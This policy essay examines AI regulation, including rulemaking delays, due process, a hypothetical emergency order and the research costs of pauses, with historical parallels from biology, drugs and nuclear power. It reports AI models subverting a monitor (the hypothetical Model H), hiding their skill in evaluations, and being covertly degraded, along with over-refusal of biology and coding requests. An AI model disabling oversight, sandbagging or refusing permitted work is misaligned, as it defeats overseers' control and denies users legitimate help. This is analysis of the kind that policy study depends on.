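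An agency with clear authority may still be too slow. According to Mark and Scher, initial White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days, public comment normally takes 30 to 60 days, and final review can take up to another 90. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. A developer that releases a flagship model every two months would release four in that period. A complex rule may need 180 days for comments, which would bring the total to 360.

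One proposal is for Congress to exempt an AI regulator from public comment and White House review. Removing the White House review makes sense because it is also an opportunity for political interference. But dropping public comment altogether would be a mistake, because the comment process is how small developers and outside scientists find out that a rule favors someone. Congress could let urgent rules take effect immediately, then have them expire after, say, nine months unless the agency has published them for comment and answered the objections by then.

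### The process that a company is owed

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. To decide how much process is enough, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much added safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in acting quickly and cheaply.

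The protection applies only to something a company is already entitled to, so a developer with a license and paying customers has a much stronger claim than one that only hopes to train a model. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. A model license would probably get at least as much protection. Mark and Scher suggest licenses that lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no developer acquires a permanent entitlement.

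In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, after Chicago officials seized allegedly rotten poultry from a warehouse without first hearing the owner. The case for acting first is stronger when an AI model is breaking into networks, but the exception only lets the government delay the hearing. In the Chicago case, the owner could still sue afterwards and argue that the poultry had been fine.

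Companies can also complain of unequal treatment. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection but only 15 feet from her neighbors. She had to prove that the village had treated her differently on purpose and without a rational basis, but not that it had acted out of ill will. A developer could use the same argument against an order that spared an equally risky rival. The developer would usually lose, since officials can nearly always name some difference between two models, but a published standard would make a weak justification easier to spot.

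### One order, from issue to appeal

Suppose Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act with three additions: written reasons, a 45-day limit and a requirement that the court hear cases quickly. The hypothetical Model H is on sale, and a power company uses it to schedule repairs. One night the model disables a monitor that keeps interrupting its work, but nobody is hurt.

On Monday at 9 a.m. the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that this was a covered incident, because the model subverted a monitoring mechanism. The secretary orders the developer to stop Model H from acting without a person's approval, but lets people keep using it to answer questions. The order describes the incident and states that the restriction will end once the developer has a monitor that Model H can't switch off and government testers have confirmed this. The developer saves the weights and logs, and warns its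 customers.

The developer has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. It submits logs that it says show an engineer at the power company had given the model permission to change the monitor's settings. The secretary has until the following Monday to reply and doesn't, so the request fails.

The developer asks the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order while the judges consider the case. They weigh how likely the developer is to win, the harm each side would suffer and the public interest, and they read the secret evidence in private. The permission in the logs helps the developer, but the judges leave the order in place because it has switched off only one function, for 45 days at most. They might well have decided differently if the secretary had shut down the whole model.

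Members of Congress have read the secretary's report and want to know why a rival company whose model did much the same thing in the spring got only a telephone call. The secretary has to point to a difference between the two incidents under the published standard or admit that there wasn't one.

On day 30 the new monitor passes its test and the order ends. The government asks the court to dismiss the case because there is nothing left to suspend. Without the duty to hurry, the case would barely have started by then. The D.C. Circuit took seven months to decide TikTok's challenge, even on an expedited schedule. Judges can still rule on an expired order if the same company is likely to face another one that would also end before a court could decide. They should here, because Model H has thousands of other customers and the developer needs to know whether a customer's permission is a defense.

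## What restrictions do to research

An order that takes a model offline also stops researchers from studying it or using it in their own work. How much that matters depends on the kind of research. Capability research makes models more powerful, for example by finding a cheaper way to train them. Safety research makes them easier to understand, test or control. Applied research uses finished models for other work, such as designing proteins or looking for flaws in a web browser.

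| Measure | Capability research | Safety research | Applied research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of one model | Continues on other models | Outsiders lose the model, and the developer's staff may lose it too | Falls back on older or rival models |
| License to release | Continues inside the company | Continues inside the company, while most outsiders wait | Waits |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Slows | Continues, with more time for each model | Continues |
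| Pause on training above a compute threshold | Large runs stop, small experiments continue | Continues on existing models, but not on larger new ones | Continues with existing models |
| Limits on research methods | Stops, even at small scale | Stops where a method also makes models more capable | Continues |

Requiring a license to release a model is a poor fit for someone who mainly fears rapid progress toward superintelligence, because it delays work by biologists and outside safety researchers but lets the company keep using the new model to build the next one. A pause on large training runs does roughly the opposite. The research limits in Barnett's plan target work that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across many sites.

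### Who lost access in June 2026

The June shutdown is the best direct evidence because it affected all three kinds of research at once. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Those users lost access for 19 days. Anthropic's foreign employees and the vetted organizations that used Mythos 5 lost access to that model for at least two weeks.

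The order's wording also covered foreign testers such as Britain's AISI, which had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order therefore barred some of the people best placed to investigate the safeguards that worried officials. A similar order could disrupt American universities, where most graduate students in computer science have long been foreign. A university laboratory would also have to find every internal tool that sends requests to the model, the problem that Greenberg Traurig described for companies, and would have fewer lawyers to help.

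The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed online, and a programmer could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. The security expert Bruce Schneier assumed that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). On that estimate, most researchers worked for 19 days with tools a few months out of date.

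Nobody has published a count of experiments that stopped or security flaws that went unrepaired because of the June order. The usual examples predate it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla had earlier used the weaker Opus 4.6 to help find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs and write code to test whether an attacker could exploit them. These examples show how much a strong model can help defenders, but not how much the June order hindered that work, because the order did not name Mythos Preview.

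The more lasting harm probably came from the repair, a new Anthropic classifier that sends harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that the returned model blocked basic biology questions. In June, security experts had warned that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The classifier is a mild case of this. The harm will be hard to measure because a researcher who gets a weaker answer seldom knows what the stronger model would have found.

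### Limits that developers set themselves

Anthropic, not the government, imposed some of the heaviest restrictions on research with Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It relaxed the block in August, so about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Biologists therefore had limited use of the model for at least seven weeks, much longer than the 19-day shutdown.

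Researchers whose biology questions Anthropic blocked may have missed a good deal of help. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, reports a tenfold speedup on protein-design tasks with Mythos. In a blind comparison that Anthropic arranged, molecular biologists preferred Mythos's hypotheses to those of specialist models about 80% of the time. Anthropic blocked the questions because the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen.

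Anthropic also tried to slow capability research by others. The system card for Fable 5 disclosed that the company had limited the model's help with building frontier models, including training pipelines and chip design, because recent models could speed up their own development. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage, which meant users would get worse answers without warning. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down the day after the release.

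Keeping the restrictions secret did the most harm to research. If a model is deliberately made to give poor answers, a researcher measuring its abilities gets a false result and has no reason to doubt it. A visible refusal does much less harm, because the researcher can record it and use another model.

These episodes make it harder to calculate how much a government order harms research. The harm depends on what the developer would have allowed without the order, and a cautious developer may already have blocked the research in question.

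### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

A well-known halt in research began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. *Trust in Science* describes these as creating self-copying DNA that carries genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining self-copying DNA to the DNA of tumor viruses and other animal viruses. Berg's group feared that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread such genes.

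The voluntary halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that containment should be part of an experiment's design and that its strength should match the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) recounts that every institution with NIH money had to follow the guidelines and that private companies complied voluntarily.

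The guidelines on recombinant DNA slowed some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security military laboratory in England, where rat DNA contaminated its samples and ruined the attempt. The company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. It succeeded first, that same year, and US regulators approved the insulin in 1982. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes a history by James Watson and John Tooze, according to which the field became a "worldwide boom industry" almost eight years after the calls for a halt. Watson later regretted having supported the halt.

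Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the early fears were greatly overstated. The NIH was able to loosen the rules over time partly because scientists had tested the danger under containment. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less dangerous to mice than the virus itself. A total ban would have prevented the experiments that showed most of the restrictions were unnecessary.

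Asilomar is good evidence that a short halt with a planned end need not cripple a field, but weaker evidence that a halt would work for AI. In 1975, one public agency paid for most of the research and few companies had a product to lose, while AI developers fund their own research from revenue and investors' money. The biologists also stopped before the technique had hurt anyone, and it never did, whereas AI models have already broken into real companies.

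### The virus pause, 2014 to 2017

Governments can also stop research by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for risky virus experiments. An agency head could waive the pause for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security" (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

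The pause in funding for gain-of-function research stopped 21 projects, but 10 of them later got money through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The rest stayed unfunded until the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Some researchers found substitutes. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes how the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team studied bird flu mutations with a system that contained no live virus, and planned to test them on real viruses once funding resumed. Paul Duprex, another virologist, complained that colleagues' work was in limbo and that they spent time justifying it.

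A formal review replaced the pause, but Epstein counts only four proposals reviewed in about seven years. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might fall under the rules. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

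The rules also kept changing. A stricter policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, but an executive order the day before gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The new policy came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026) and restricts some research abroad. Officials now judge a project by its possible consequences instead of by a short list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The policy also sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban that use (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring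 AI dangers*, 2026).

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, considered them important for developing countermeasures. The pause did not settle the disagreement, because 11 frozen projects are too few to show what the world lost, and nobody can count the accidents the pause may have prevented.

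The virus rules covered only research with federal funding, and a similar rule for AI would stop research at university laboratories but not at the largest developers. A pause that lasts until officials finish a policy can also go on for years, even when it affects only a few projects.

### Delay in drug approval

Economists have measured the drawbacks of caution much more closely for medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in about 10,000 children, Congress began to require proof that a new drug works. Few of those children were in the United States, where the FDA had held up approval. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that launches of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it.

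Regulation caused only part of the fall in new drugs per research dollar in the United States. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the country with Britain, whose rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Causes specific to the United States, including its stricter law, therefore account for roughly a factor of two.

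Since 1992, the FDA has reviewed drugs faster, working to deadlines and using fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They gave 56,000 as an extreme upper limit on the years lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data.

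The lesson about staff probably applies well to AI. An agency with enough testers could shorten its reviews without lowering its standard, while one with a deadline but too few testers might approve models in the last week without proper review. Weighing lives saved against lives lost would be much harder for AI. Philipson and colleagues could put an upper limit on the harm because they knew which drugs had proved unsafe and who took them. A dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the worst case.

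### Nuclear construction costs

Opponents of AI licensing often point to nuclear power, which became so expensive in the United States that utilities almost stopped ordering reactors. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, especially for reactors still under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Costs fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors.

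South Korea has safety rules too, so having rules can't by itself explain the difference. In a 2020 analysis, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the American cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision exists to satisfy regulators, though, so these expenses are hard to separate completely from the cost of regulation. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation.

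The restrictions also contributed to deaths from air pollution, which would not appear in any accident report. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million such deaths since 1971. Each reactor that a utility canceled and replaced with a coal plant reduced the number of deaths prevented.

The figures for nuclear plants are a poor guide to the cost of an AI license, because an AI training run takes months rather than ten years and developers can copy a finished model for almost nothing. The point about changing requirements is more useful, because a developer may have to repeat weeks of work on tens of thousands of chips if officials demand a new kind of monitor halfway through a run. Officials should settle the requirements before training starts and apply later changes to the next model, unless they find a serious danger.

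### Whether safety research needs the newest models

People who oppose a pause often argue that it would stop the research needed to end it, and they have good recent evidence. Tests on earlier models did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave. GPT-6 Astra can hide its skill in evaluations, an ability worth studying because weaker models may lack it. A researcher with only 2023 models could not have learned much about either problem.

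Supporters of a pause reply that safety researchers have plenty of models but not enough time. This is also largely true. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they needed a model to help read them. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out after the company had released newer ones. Access to the newest model is of limited help if it arrives before anyone has understood the previous one.

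Researchers need both access to a model that shows the dangerous behavior and time to study it before its successor appears. Pausing development at the current frontier would give them both for a while. The pause would become less useful as they solved the problems that can be studied in existing models, and nobody knows whether that would take one year or ten.

A pause also helps safety only if researchers use the time to work on it. During a pause on large runs, a developer could move capability researchers to safety work, or it could have them develop cheaper training methods to use once the pause ended. A government that wants the safety work might have to fund it, or make progress on specified safety problems a condition for ending the pause.

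### Lives lost to late discoveries

The drug studies suggest a way to think about the harm done by waiting. If a new model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and a restriction delays them all by 75 days, about 20,500 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The number is hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound, and people who favor restrictions should not treat delay as harmless.

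Supporters can make a similar calculation. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so whether 75 days of testing would achieve it is a matter of judgment.

Restrictions also do less harm when something else is holding up the treatment. A company may use a model to find a promising molecule in an afternoon, but it still needs years of trials. If it already has more candidates than it can test, getting a better model later doesn't delay any cure. Otherwise, patients wait longer by the full length of the delay. A pause does even less harm if existing models stay available, because scientists lose only the improvements a newer model would have brought.

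### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another objection is that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterward. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles each year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the slow end of Barnett's range. After a two-year pause on large runs, a developer could start one with 36 times (2 × 2 × 3 × 3) the effective computing power of the largest run before the pause. Without the pause, it might have released six models in that time, each with about 1.8 times the effective computing power of the last, and testers would have had five chances to notice something worrying before the sixth.

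The objection assumes that chips and methods would keep improving at the usual pace while large training runs are illegal. Companies would still want chips to serve customers, but they would probably want fewer chips. Progress in methods is harder to stop, as biologists saw in the 1970s. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg's group at Stanford held back from some recombinant DNA work in 1971, but unforeseen discoveries soon overtook its moratorium. One of them, by Berg's student Janet Mertz, made the technique much simpler.

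A law could avoid the sudden jump by ending the pause gradually, with a compute limit that rises every few months after tests on the latest models. In the example above, the limit would have to start at about a ninth of the size of the largest earlier run, because the methods would have become nine times as efficient. This would make the pause longer for the most ambitious developers.

### A 75-day wait

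The effect of a shorter delay depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. Take a developer that finishes a new model every 120 days, or about three a year. The law then requires it to hold each finished model for 75 days before releasing it. If the developer may not start on the next model until the wait is over, each cycle takes 195 days and it releases about 1.9 models a year. If a share *f* of the wait can overlap with development, the formula is:

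days between models = 120 + 75 × (1 − f)

| Share of the wait that overlaps | Days between models | Models a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 1.9 |
| Half | 157.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 135 | 2.7 |
| All | 120 | 3.0 |

If the wait fully overlaps with development of the next model, the developer keeps its old pace and every model reaches the public 75 days late. Without any overlap, the delay grows with each model, and the fourth comes out on day 780 instead of day 480, which is 300 days late. For scientists who want better tools, whether the wait can overlap with development therefore matters more than whether it lasts 60 days or 90.

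Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between these cases, because a company couldn't use the new model to build the next one but could keep working with the old model. If staff worked at 80% of their usual speed with the old model, they would make 60 days' worth of progress during a 75-day wait. They would then need another 60 days at full speed, so the cycle would take 135 days.

A waiting period before release gives outside testers time to review a model, even if the developer works on its next model throughout. METR's study of Anthropic took about 77 days, so a 75-day wait leaves time for nearly all of a serious outside review before a model goes on sale. But if the next model is already half built by then, the findings may come too late to change its design.

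### Exemptions for safety research

Almost any pause needs an exception for safety research, but the label "safety" is a poor guide to which work should qualify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions. It also turned awkward language models into products that people would pay for. Testers give a model extra training and better tools to find out the worst it can do, which makes it more capable, and researchers who study deception may train a model to deceive.

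Virologists have argued about the same problem for more than a decade. In 2016 a federal advisory board proposed judging an experiment by the pathogen it could be "reasonably anticipated" to create. Some scientists objected that nobody knows an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that a rule for preventing dangerous experiments has to rely on forecasts, since it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have started. The White House guidance of 2017 then exempted vaccine development and surveillance of natural viruses. Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to the surveillance exemption, arguing that a good purpose doesn't make a new strain any safer.

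Inglesby's point applies to AI. An exemption should depend on what an experiment could produce and how well the laboratory can contain it, not on whether the researcher works in a safety department. Four conditions would cover most of the danger:

- The experiment stays below a compute limit, which can be higher for laboratories with better security.
- The model runs in isolation, and the developer may not sell it or use it to build a successor.
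- The researchers stop and report if the model passes a level of ability that they set beforehand.
- Someone outside the company approves the plan.

Under one NIH stop rule, a grantee working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology had to halt and report if any of its combined viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. An AI version might require researchers to halt an experiment when a model's score on a hacking test doubled. Such a rule works only if researchers report promptly, so officials would need access to the test records.

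Even these conditions would misclassify some work. A method that makes a model's reasoning easier to read could also improve that reasoning. Reviewers could allow the experiment but delay publication until the developer had checked for such effects, though a mandatory delay might face a First Amendment challenge. Reviewers should also expect honest disagreement. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, shouted at each other in a hearing over whether the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Epstein attributes much of that argument to their different definitions of the term.

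A legal exemption is little help to researchers who can't get access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists says company terms often forbid outsiders to test whether a model will help with an attack, and it has argued for legal protection for good-faith testing. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert calls for a program that gives academics and nonprofit researchers versions without the safeguards. Developers would need to check the researchers' identities and how they store their work, as they already do for corporate customers. A government that pauses the release of new models could let developers keep them only if they give some approved outside researchers access. Otherwise the pause would leave safety research to the companies' own staff.

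### The request to pause cryptography research

In cryptography, the same discovery can both help an attacker read secret messages and warn everyone else to change their codes. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

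On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

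Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered on December 5 with a joint statement that neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It remains unclear whether the request came from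 the NSA or another part of the administration, and whether it took the form the Times described.

There is a reasonable case for a brief pause. A written attack is easy to copy, and the companies rely on their own security to protect it. If spies are more likely to steal an attack than to find it themselves, each new discovery adds to the danger until banks and governments have changed their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer.

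But a pause at two American companies would not stop a foreign laboratory from looking for weaknesses that already exist in codes. Willison (2026) quotes a cryptographer who said, at the time of the HAWK attack, that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing replacements for the old ones. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone relied on it, whereas a pause in July would have left the flaw for someone else to find.

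The companies say they are continuing the search but restricting its findings. That seems better than stopping the search, provided their security is good enough, though officials may know that it isn't. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed, unreleased models. If that is right, the government controls releases much more tightly than the public record suggested, and outside researchers can't find out which work it has stopped.
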